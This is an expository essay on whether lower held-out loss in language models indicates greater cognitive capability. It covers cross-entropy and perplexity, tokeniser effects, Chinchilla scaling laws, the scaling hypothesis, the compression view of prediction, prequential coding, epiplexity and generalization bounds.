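# Does lower held-out loss mean greater cognitive capability in language models?

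## What held-out loss measures and what the scaling hypothesis claims

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train it by running enormous amounts of text through the network and adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it) so that the pieces that actually came next get higher probabilities. They then score its predictions on text they kept out of the training data. This score is the held-out loss, and lower is better.

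Held-out loss is easy to compute and falls smoothly as models grow. It directly measures skill at guessing text, but most people who care about it are interested in other abilities, such as finding the bug in a program or proving a theorem. How well loss indicates those abilities became a practical question in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers compare their models by loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. His counterpart at Anthropic replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit.

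### Predicting the next token

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on language models*, gives the unfinished sentence "On weekends, Dartmouth students like to". The model has to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, from "a" and "aardvark" through "drink" and "study" to "zucchini", and these probabilities must sum to 1. Doing this well takes a little grammar, since the next word should be a verb, and a little knowledge of students. Other sentences require arithmetic or geography, which is why Wei describes next-word prediction on large data as "massively multi-task learning".

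A network with enough parameters can memorise passages, so a low loss on its training text may reflect only memorisation. Held-out text rules this out if the model was not trained on it. Public web pages are a risky choice because they are widely copied, and a copy may be in the training data. OpenAI uses its own private code instead. In the notes *GPT 4.5*, a member of the team behind that model calls the internal codebase "a very good held out". *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all scored on one fixed sample of that code.

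The figures describe base models. A base model is the product of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token. It continues text, so it may follow a question with five more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, chiefly through fine-tuning on examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A developer can therefore make its product much more able without changing the loss figure. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the metric misses "at least half the picture". Pachocki answers that the later methods mostly harness an intelligence that pretraining has already produced.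 If so, the base model's loss measures the intelligence that post-training builds on, and the open question is how much post-training adds.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

The loss is a cross-entropy: the average, over all tokens in the held-out text, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of T tokens,

cross-entropy = −(1/T) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token T)]

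where each p is the probability given everything before that token. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit; with natural logarithms it is the nat, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Take the sentence "The cat sat down", treat each word as one token, and suppose a model gave these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Minus log, in bits | Minus log, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 2 | 1.386 |
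| cat | 1/16 | 4 | 2.773 |
| sat | 1/8 | 3 | 2.079 |
| down | 1/2 | 1 | 0.693 |
| Total | 1/1024 | 10 | 6.931 |
| Average | | 2.5 | 1.733 |

The cross-entropy is 2.5 bits, or 1.733 nats, per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so here it is 2^2.5, or equivalently e^1.733, which is 5.66. On average, the model's uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among 5.66 equally likely words. "Log-perplexity", the term in OpenAI's charts, is another name for cross-entropy.

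The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the model had given "down" a probability of 1/32, the total would be 14 bits and the perplexity 11.3, so a single poor guess would double the perplexity of the whole sentence. If the model gives a token a probability of exactly zero and that token then appears, the loss is infinite.

### Why per-token figures from different tokenisers do not compare

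Averaging over tokens causes trouble as soon as two models cut the same text differently. Suppose two models score one text of 1,000 bytes (a byte is roughly one English character):

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 nats | 0.65 nats |
| Perplexity per token | 2.23 | 1.92 |
| Loss for the whole text | 200 nats | 208 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.300 |

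Model 2 has the lower loss per token but is the worse predictor, because it gave the whole text a lower probability. Its loss per token is lower only because its total loss is divided among more, shorter tokens, each easier to guess. Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the total loss in bits (nats divided by 0.693) by the text's length in bytes, which is the same for every tokeniser.

OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the company's published curve may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict, so an uncorrected curve would make the later models look worse than they are.

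Bits per byte still depends on which text one picks. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, report it for their model Chinchilla on the many parts of The Pile, a public collection of text. Its loss was 0.337 bits per byte on program code from GitHub and 1.111, more than three times as high, on a set of mathematics problems. A loss figure therefore means little unless one knows which text it was measured on.

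### Scaling laws and the floor under them

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls along a power law as model size, data or computing power grows: each tenfold increase brings a fixed proportional improvement. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted their losses with a formula that became the standard one:

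L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the penalty for a finite network, because even a perfectly trained model of size N falls short of the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens. The published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Because the exponents are small, halving the size penalty takes nearly eight times the parameters, and halving the data penalty takes about twelve times the data.

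Two DeepMind models illustrate the formula. Gopher, the earlier one, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same amount of compute. The formula gives Gopher a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25, for a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, for a loss of 1.94. Gopher was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. The 2020 work had encouraged this imbalance by recommending that, given ten times the compute, a model be made 5.5 times larger but trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing both equally. They attribute much of the difference to the earlier group's use of one fixed training schedule for every model, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to.

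E is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor. Hoffmann and colleagues equate it with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that remains even for a reader who has understood everything. After the words "my sister has named her cat", for example, no amount of intelligence will make the next word certain. The fitted floor of 1.69 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 5.4. By the fitted numbers, scaling could remove at most about 0.25 of Chinchilla's 1.94 nats, so a small share of the total loss may be a large share of the possible improvement.

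E, however, is an extrapolation rather than a measurement. It comes from extending a fitted curve to infinite model size and data, and it applies to one mix of text and one tokeniser. The formula's constants are also uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the original data, refitted the formula and got substantially different values; the published fit described the reconstructed data badly. Even the original work's own methods disagree far from the data. For a model of ten trillion parameters, one method calls for 292 trillion training tokens and the formula calls for 1,425 trillion. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula describes the data it was fitted to well, but that its predictions get worse as the target model's compute increases beyond that of the models used for fitting.

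The practical advice has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that α and β are roughly equal in practice, which makes the best ratio of tokens to parameters nearly constant, at about 20. Developers now often train small models far past that ratio on purpose, because small models are cheap to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the small Llama 3 model at about 1,875 tokens per parameter.

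Why should loss follow a power law at all? For the data term, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, give a derivation with no fitted parameters. It starts from two measurable facts about text:

- Tokens n places apart are correlated, and the correlation fades with distance roughly as n^−κ. (The paper writes β for κ, which is unrelated to the β above.)
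- The next token becomes more predictable as the reader sees more of what came before. The uncertainty that further context could still remove shrinks roughly as n^−γ.

With P tokens of training data, sampling noise is of order 1/√P, and a model cannot learn from a correlation weaker than the noise. The furthest distance from which the model can draw useful information is therefore where the correlation equals the noise, and it grows as P^(1/2κ). Substituting this distance into the second fact implies that the loss above the floor should shrink as P^(−γ/2κ).

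For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, the measured values are γ = 0.325 and κ = 0.88, and the predicted exponent is 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Small transformers trained from scratch on each set followed the predicted slopes. At these exponents, doubling the data removes about 12% of the excess loss on the stories and 9% on Wikipedia. The account bears on whether lower loss means greater capability because it attributes the gains from more data to the use of longer stretches of context. Cagnetta and colleagues tested it only up to distances of a few tens of tokens, enough to cover syntax and a few sentences of a story. It is unknown whether the account holds for models trained on trillions of tokens.

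Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, examine the size term. They added new tasks to the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, varying each task's frequency and complexity. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. Small networks use their capacity on common patterns, and each update for a common pattern tends to overwrite what the network had just learned about a rare one. At least in this set-up, then, part of the reduction in loss from a larger model corresponds to skills that the smaller one lacks.

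### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis goes beyond scaling laws, which describe only loss, to make a claim about abilities. Its standard form comes from Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), dated 28 May 2020, the month OpenAI announced GPT-3. The strong version holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and complex behaviour will "emerge naturally" because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on all the data. The weak version, which Branwen attributes to the DeepMind of that time, holds that compute matters but people still have to invent the right algorithms, module by module.

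Branwen calls the link to loss the pretraining thesis. A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur brings that down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to between 3 and 4. Learning that "Washington" tends to appear near "Jefferson" takes it below 3. At about 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 a sample can pass for human writing for a few sentences. Branwen estimates that human readers need about 0.7. On this view, which the essay sums up as "The last bits are deepest," the remaining gap consists of everything the model still gets wrong, including causality, common sense and the motives of characters in a scene.

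One of Branwen's examples shows how little such things affect the loss. A sentence about Janelle eating ice cream continues with "because she likes sweet things". A model that doesn't understand names and pronouns has to give "he" and "she" equal probability, which adds one bit of loss. The sentence has 73 characters, so fully mastering this lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, and only in sentences where the choice comes up.

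If understanding lowers loss by such small amounts, then a model pushed close enough to the floor must have acquired a great deal of it, which supports the scaling hypothesis. But the small amounts also make loss a weaker gauge of understanding, because a drop of 0.01 bits per character could equally come from a better memory for place names, and we can't tell which from the average. Branwen himself raised a version of this worry, that a network might learn only surface facts and never reach the deeper regularities, or might need more text than exists. He thought GPT-3 had largely answered it, since the model could pick up new tasks from a few examples, an ability that nobody had predicted from the loss curve. The later literature on emergent abilities starts from cases like this.

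Branwen also estimated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. That comparison appears to mix units. The 3.3 is in bits, because it uses a base-2 logarithm, while the 1.73 comes from a scaling formula in nats. GPT-2's loss in nats was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. Branwen's argument still holds, because the gain in ability was the same, but readers who relied on these figures overestimated the drop in loss that accompanied it.

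### Three claims that often go under one name

People who say that lower loss means more intelligence may have any of three things in mind.

The most modest version of the claim is that lower loss goes with greater capability within one family of models, where a single developer keeps the tokeniser and the kind of data much the same and mainly varies size and training. An OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4.5* said of successive GPT models that "Lower test loss means greater intelligence". Chinchilla and Gopher are close to such a pair. In Hoffmann and colleagues' tables, Chinchilla has the lower loss on all 19 parts of The Pile and scores higher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Gopher scores higher on four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. So even under favourable conditions, the claim is about average ability, and particular skills can be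 exceptions.

A bolder claim is that loss ranks models across families, so that a single number could compare different companies' models. Pachocki's proposal to compare developers needs something like this to be true. The same tables give figures for both Gopher and Jurassic-1, a model from another company, AI21 Labs, on 16 parts of The Pile. Gopher has the lower bits per byte on eight, Jurassic-1 on seven, and they tie on one, so which model predicts better depends on the kind of text, such as chat logs or old novels. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose not to compare models trained on different datasets by their loss on any fixed text, and used a set of benchmarks instead. The best evidence for comparing models by loss comes from Ivanov, who in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured 19 open models on web text, code and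 a miscellaneous mix, correcting for tokenisers. The three sets of scores correlated strongly. Modern models may have trained on similar enough material for the choice of text to matter less than it did in 2022.

The boldest claim is that intelligence consists in predicting well, and so in having a low loss. Branwen comes near it when he asks of a model that predicts every string as well as a person does, "how could we say that it doesn't truly understand everything?" His question supports the weaker claim that a low enough loss would be sufficient for understanding. If intelligence were the same thing as low loss, a high loss would also have to mean a lack of intelligence. Ivanov offers a counterexample. A model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text containing one, but can otherwise be as capable as you like. The defect is easy to repair, as a defender could point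 out, since giving Z a probability of one in a million would cap the loss at about 20 bits each time it appears. But the repair would lower the loss without making the model more intelligent.

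## The argument from information theory: to predict is to compress

The oldest reason to expect low loss to go with ability comes from data compression. A model that predicts a text well can store it in few bits, and storing a text in few bits takes knowledge of its patterns. It is a theorem that good predictors make good compressors, but it is harder to settle whether compressing well takes anything like intelligence. The answer depends partly on what one counts as part of the compressed file.

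### From probabilities to code lengths

A code replaces each possible message with a string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword. To let the reader know where each codeword ends, we can require that no codeword be the beginning of another. A one-bit codeword then uses up half of the available strings, and a two-bit codeword uses up a quarter, so a good code keeps its short codewords for likely messages. By the source coding theorem, which Claude Shannon proved in 1948, a message of probability p should take −log₂ p bits, and no code can have an average length below the entropy, which is the average of −log₂ p over all messages.

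Nobody knows the true probabilities of English sentences, so a practical coder has to use a model's estimates. The average code length is then the model's cross-entropy. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that training a language model to lower its loss also trains it to be a better compressor.

Rounding looks like a problem. A token with probability 0.9 should take 0.15 bits, and a file can't contain 0.15 of a binary digit. Arithmetic coding gets round this by turning the whole text into a single number between 0 and 1. Take "The cat sat down" again, with the same probabilities as before:

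1. The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the slice for "The". Its width is 1/4.
2. It divides that slice among all possible second tokens and keeps the part for "cat". The width is now 1/4 × 1/16 = 1/64.
3. "Sat" narrows the slice to 1/512 and "down" to 1/1024, which is the probability the model gave to the whole sentence.
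4. The coder writes out a binary fraction that picks out a place inside the final slice. For a slice 1/1024 wide, 11 binary digits are always enough.

The code is one bit longer than the ideal length of 10 bits. This overhead is always less than two bits for the whole text, so it is negligible for a book. To decode the number, the receiver runs the same model, finds which of the first token's slices contains the number, and reads off "The". The receiver then feeds "The" back into the model and repeats the process for the next token. A model's total cross-entropy on a text is therefore within two bits of the size of a file from which anyone with the same model can recover the text exactly.

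Conversely, any compressor implies probabilities, since a continuation that adds few bits to the compressed file counts as likely. Delétang and colleagues used the ordinary file compressor gzip this way to complete half-finished images, and the results were much noisier than those from the language model Chinchilla.

In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) compressed a megabyte of English news from 2026, published after the release of the open Qwen3 models he was testing. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. Gzip reduced the news to 3.03 bits per byte, and the newer zstd reduced it to 2.47. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reduced it to 0.80, and one with 14 billion reduced it to 0.60. On James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, much of which is in invented words, the larger model only got down to 1.87.

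### The shortest possible description

The limit on how far a string can be compressed is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million digits of π look random, but a short program can generate them, so their complexity is low. Most strings can't be compressed much, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. At most about one string in a thousand has a description even 10 bits shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes a string's complexity by no more than a fixed amount, which is the same for every string.

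Ray Solomonoff turned the same idea into a method of prediction in 1964. Take every program that makes predictions, give each one a weight of 2^(−its length in bits), and average their predictions. Because the average S includes every program q with at least that weight,

S(text) ≥ 2^(−length of q) × q(text)

and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

total loss of S ≤ total loss of q + length of q.

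So the total loss of Solomonoff's mixture exceeds that of the best program by at most the program's length in bits, however long the text is. If the best predictor of some text is a program of a million bits, then over a billion tokens the mixture does worse by at most 0.001 bits per token. The mixture will eventually exploit any pattern that a computer can describe, and it formalizes Occam's razor by picking up simply described patterns soonest.

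Nobody can run it. Finding the shortest program for a text is provably beyond any computer, since it would mean knowing which of all possible programs ever finish. The minimum description length principle is the workable substitute. One chooses a class of models that one can search, and within it prefers the model that minimises

bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data using the model.

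A complicated model earns its place only if it shortens the data by more than its own extra length.

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested in a 2023 talk, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, that training a large network is a miniature version of the ideal search. A network is a small computer with limited memory and steps, and training looks for a good program to run on it. Larger networks should then come closer to the ideal compressor.

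Limits on computing time change what counts as a pattern. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret key into a long string of bits. If the key has 256 bits and the output has a million, the output's Kolmogorov complexity is 256 bits plus the length of the program. But if such generators are as secure as cryptographers believe, no learner with a realistic amount of computing time can predict the output noticeably better than by guessing, so it needs about a million bits to encode it. Almost all of the output is then noise to such a learner, even though an ideal compressor would find almost all of it to be pattern. For the same reason, the loss floor that researchers fit to results from real networks may lie above the true entropy of text.

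### Why a short code should need understanding

Sutskever's best-known illustration is a detective novel. In a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang the day after GPT-4's release, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he imagined having to predict the culprit's name on the last page, just as the detective is about to reveal it. If there are ten equally plausible suspects, a reader who has followed nothing needs 3.3 bits to encode the name, while a reader who has solved the case needs almost none. He claimed more generally that text is "a projection of the world", so a network that compresses it well enough has to represent the people and events that produced it.

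Finzi and colleagues note that the novel's author never had to solve the murder. An author can pick the culprit first and then plant the clues, while the reader has to infer the culprit from the clues. Prediction may therefore require an ability that the process behind the text never used, which strengthens the argument. The researchers tested this on small models. A program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of transition probabilities, and the model saw the table with some of it missing. The program only had to look up probabilities, but the best predictor must use the visible part of the table and also estimate the missing part from the sequence so far. The trained models reached the loss that requires doing both. In a harder version, where the hidden information was difficult to work out from the output, the computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden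 bits. So a low enough loss can require inference, but a given model may never reach that loss.

In his talk, Sutskever also offered an explanation of why learning to predict one thing helps with another. A very good compressor given two files together will use patterns in the first to shorten the second. The number of bits this saves, compared with compressing the files separately, measures how much they have in common. If one file is the web and the other is a set of exam questions with answers, compressing the web well should help with the exam. His evidence was a 2020 OpenAI project in which models that were better at predicting the next pixel of an image also had internal representations that were more useful for recognising objects. He conceded that one can explain the GPT models without this argument, by saying that they have learned which text tends to follow which.

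Jack Rae, first author of DeepMind's Gopher paper, gave the argument its slogan with the title of his 2023 talk, "Compression for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He proposed that researchers aim for the shortest lossless description of all useful data, counting the program that trains the model toward its length but not the trained weights. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) uses the same phrase and connects compression with learning speed. In Ren's experiments, small networks learned simpler mappings faster.

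Sutskever sounded less satisfied by November 2025, when he said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever* that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His remark suggests that a network can greatly reduce its loss without learning as efficiently as the ideal compressor does. But it doesn't refute the detective argument, which is about what a good enough predictor would have to know.

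### What addition is worth in bits

A smaller example than a novel allows an exact calculation. Suppose a held-out text contains sums of two three-digit numbers, each drawn at random from 000 to 999, and treat each answer as one token. The model has not seen these particular sums, so it cannot have memorised the answers. Its loss depends on how much it knows about addition:

| What the model knows | Bits per answer | Contribution to average loss, if 1 token in 10,000 is such an answer |
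|---|---|---|
| Only that the total lies between 0 and 1,998 | 11.0 | 0.0011 |
| How often each total occurs | 10.7 | 0.0011 |
| How to add the last digits as well | 7.4 | 0.0007 |
| How to add | almost 0 | almost 0 |

When the model learns to add, its loss on each answer falls from 10.7 bits to almost zero, but its average loss falls by only about 0.001 bits. That is about 0.04% of Chinchilla's fitted loss of 1.94 nats (2.8 bits), which is too small a change to see on a loss curve.

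The example also shows why compression favours the rule over a list of answers. There are a million possible pairs, and a table of all their totals would take about 1.3 megabytes. A program for addition is far shorter. If it took 2,000 bits, it would save space once the text contained more than about 190 sums, and each later answer would take almost no extra space. In a text with only ten sums, storing the answers would take less space.

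The numbers fit Branwen's view that a model makes the easy reductions in loss first and that the last small reductions come from the hardest abilities. But they show only that a tiny drop in loss can come from gaining a hard ability, not that any particular tiny drop does.

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses what models learn and in what order. It uses the Kolmogorov structure function, which gives the length of the shortest code for a text achievable with a model of each size. A small model should use its capacity on syntax, which recurs everywhere. A larger one can add common facts and then rarer ones, until only noise is left to memorise. In the paper's simplified mathematical model of text, the excess loss after training on N sentences has two parts. The syntax part shrinks at least as fast as 1/N (up to logarithmic factors), and the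 knowledge part at least as fast as 1/N^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1 and depends on how the facts are distributed. If α is 0.5, a hundred times more data cuts the bound on the syntax part by a factor of 100 but the bound on the knowledge part by a factor of only 10.

Their experiments used artificial facts about individuals, some mentioned far more often than others, and the results matched the prediction. Small models learned only the most frequent facts and kept giving wrong answers about facts below a certain frequency, even after thorough training.

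This supports the claim that easy savings come first. It gives less support to the idea that the last bits are the deepest, because the order in these results depends on frequency, and a rare fact, such as an obscure footballer's birthplace, may involve no reasoning. Still, a model short of capacity gains more from learning the rule for addition, which helps with a million different sums, than from learning a birthplace, which helps with one question. Pan and colleagues' artificial text contains no skills like addition, so the experiment by Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues described earlier is more relevant. In that experiment, only larger models learned tasks that were both rare and complex. The last bits probably include both skills and trivia.

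### Should the weights count?

A compressed file is useless without the program that unpacks it, and for a language model that program includes billions of parameters. Delétang and colleagues measured how much this matters on enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia:

| Compressor | Compressed size, % of original | Including the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 |
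| LZMA2 (used by the 7zip program) | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla is the best compressor in this comparison only if the compressed size excludes its weights, because including them turns one gigabyte of data into 140 gigabytes. The smallest Qwen3 model Greene tested is also large relative to the data it compresses, and he estimates that it would need to compress about 2.9 gigabytes of news before it beat zstd.

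Counting the weights prevents someone from writing the text into the program and calling the compressed file empty. Testing on text the model cannot have seen also prevents this. On news written after the weights were fixed, a model of any size can produce a short code only by using patterns that carry over from its training data. The weights therefore need not count when judging ability from held-out loss. Enwik9 isn't a clean test because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so its 8.3% may partly reflect memorization.

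Images and sound are a better test of generality, because Chinchilla trained mainly on text. In the paper's table, it compressed small greyscale image patches to 48.0% of their original size and recorded speech to 21.0%, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG and 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. The abstract gives somewhat lower figures for Chinchilla. The 3.2-million-parameter network, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images. Chinchilla must have learned the patterns in each patch while processing it.

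There is also a way to account for the model in full without sending its weights. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, describe it with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the same set of pictures, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. They agree in advance on a network and a training procedure. Alice sends the first few labels without any model. Both of them train the network on those labels and use it to encode the next batch, then retrain on everything so far, and so on to the end. Bob finishes with all the labels and the same trained network as Alice, though she never sent him a single weight. Statisticians call this prequential coding, from "predictive sequential". These were the costs in thousands of bits, for a set of handwritten digits (MNIST) and one of small photographs (CIFAR10):

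| Method | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Sending the weights at full precision | more than 8,600 | more than 428,000 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

Large networks do compress their data, even when the code length includes the model. Blier and Ollivier also tried random labels. An ordinary network can memorise these perfectly, so its training score alone can look like evidence of learning. Under a method that counts the information in the weights, the total code length was the same as with no model.

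Language models mostly see each piece of training text once, so their loss on each new batch measures how well they predict text they haven't seen. The sum of these losses over the whole run, which is the area under the training curve, is the length of a prequential code for the training data. The number of parameters isn't part of the calculation. Held-out loss at the end of training is only the height at which the curve ends. Two models can have the same final loss even if one learned much faster and so has a shorter code. If intelligence includes learning quickly from little data, final loss doesn't measure that part of it.

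A model also learns as it reads a long document, and its summed loss over the document is the length of a prequential code. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* uses this equivalence to argue that training for next-token prediction favours models that quickly find simple explanations of the text in their context. That would help explain why GPT-3 could learn new tasks from a few examples.

### Compression contests

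People have held competitions on this idea for about twenty years. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter set up the Hutter Prize, which rewards lossless compression of Wikipedia. Matt Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark uses enwik9 and counts the size of the decoder, including any trained weights, towards the score. Mahoney reasons, as Sutskever does, that spelling, grammar and facts all make the next word easier to predict.

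*tufazip* (He, 2026) describes an entry that took second place on Mahoney's benchmark in September 2026. It compressed the billion bytes to 105,388,353, or 0.84 bits per byte, and was the best entry to rely on a neural network alone for its predictions. The submission contains a pretrained model of only 4.33 megabytes, which the program expands into a network of 163 million parameters. The method is a form of prequential coding in which the network starts out pretrained and keeps learning as it compresses the file, while the decoder repeats the same learning as it decompresses.

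The contests are an odd test of whether compression measures intelligence, because they count a model's weights toward the compressed size. Chinchilla has over 400 times as many parameters as He's network and can answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, but it would score worse than not compressing at all, because its weights are larger than the one gigabyte of text. The contests reward learning as much as possible from one encyclopedia, which is a different skill from already knowing a great deal. When researchers exclude the weights and test on text from outside the training data, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* did in 2024, compression correlates closely with average benchmark scores.

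### Learned structure and leftover noise

The files in all these experiments contain both regularities that the model has learned and details that it could not predict. Loss measures only the unpredicted details. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, therefore prefer to describe training as lossy compression, like that used for MP3 files, in which the network keeps what helps it predict and discards the rest.

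Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what the network has kept. They choose, from all programs that run within a time limit T, the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and the data encoded with it. The length of the program is the *epiplexity* of the data (from "epistemic complexity"), and the length of the encoded data is its time-bounded entropy, which corresponds to loss. A simple estimate of epiplexity is the area under the training curve and above the final loss, because this area counts the bits needed to encode the data early in training but no longer needed by the end.

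Three simple rules for generating patterns of black and white cells show that loss and epiplexity can vary independently. Each rule determines a cell's next colour from its own colour and its neighbours', and the model had to predict the pattern after 48 steps. With rule 15, the loss fell at once because there was little to learn. With rule 30, it hardly fell at all, because the result looks random to any feasible predictor. With rule 54, it fell slowly over a long period as the model found more and more structure. Epiplexity is equally low for rules 15 and 30, although the loss is low for rule 15 and high for rule 30.

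One can apply the estimate to Chinchilla, using the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to approximate its training curve. Over 1.4 trillion tokens, the area above the final loss is about 16 gigabytes and the area below it is about 490, so by this estimate only about 3% of the code is learned structure. Even 16 gigabytes may be too high, since Finzi and colleagues find that this shortcut typically gives several times the value of their stricter method. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that a closely related area puts an upper limit on the average description length of a trained network, but their proof assumes that the network fits its training data almost perfectly, which large language models do not.

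The most direct challenge to loss as a guide to capability is a chess experiment by Finzi and colleagues, who trained models on the same games written in two ways. In one version, the moves came before the final position, so the model could compute the position by following the moves. In the other, the position came first, and the model had to infer the moves that led to it. The second version was harder to predict, so the model trained on it had a higher loss, but by their estimate it also learned more structure. After further training on new tasks, the two models did equally well at chess puzzles, and the higher-loss model was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

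Someone who defends loss as a measure of capability could reply that the models were predicting different sequences, so their losses can't be compared, just as a loss on program code can't be compared with a loss on novels. That is fair, but it doesn't settle whether two models with the same loss on the same text could have learned different amounts.

More learned structure isn't always better, either. Finzi and colleagues also trained models on rule 54 with increasing amounts of computation. At first the models seem to have built a growing catalogue of moving shapes and what happens when they collide. Past a certain amount of computation, a model that could work through the intermediate steps did better, and its epiplexity dropped sharply. It had probably learned to apply the rule itself, which predicts everything the catalogue does and takes far fewer bits to write down.

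## The argument from learning theory: Occam's razor and unseen data

The compression argument shows that a good predictor has to capture the patterns in its text. Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule fitted to some examples will work on others, so it addresses whether those patterns carry over to new text. Bengio and Whitammer (2024) state the usual connection between compression and generalization in *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician*, writing that a learner that can explain its data in fewer bits "will provably generalize better".

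There is a short proof of this, but the most common use of a held-out score does not need it. A low held-out loss already shows that a model will predict more text from the same source well, however complicated the model is. Occam's razor matters for explaining why training produces a model that works on unseen text, and for any hope that the model will also work on new kinds of text.

### What a held-out score guarantees

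Suppose someone tests a finished model on n items, drawn independently from one source, and the loss on each item lies between 0 and 1. The average loss on the sample will differ by luck from the model's true average over the whole source. Hoeffding's inequality limits the luck:

probability of a difference greater than t ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is 0.0014 for a million test items. The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or simplicity, so the same guarantee would hold for a lookup table with a trillion entries, provided nobody used the test items to build it.

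The philosopher Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: Regularization*, cautions that such guarantees describe the procedure before anyone draws the sample. Concluding that a particular score, once known, is probably accurate takes a further step of reasoning, though most scientists take it every day.

Cross-entropy doesn't fit the formula because it has no upper limit. One remedy is to mix a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a 1% share of guessing, the loss on a token can't exceed about 22 bits, and the mixing raises the loss by at most 0.015 bits per token. The margin for a million independent tokens is then 22 times 0.0014, or about 0.03 bits.

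Tokens from the same document are not independent, however. If the million tokens come from a thousand documents, the safe sample size is a thousand, and the margin grows to almost a full bit. This margin is a worst case, because average loss varies far less between real documents than the formula allows.

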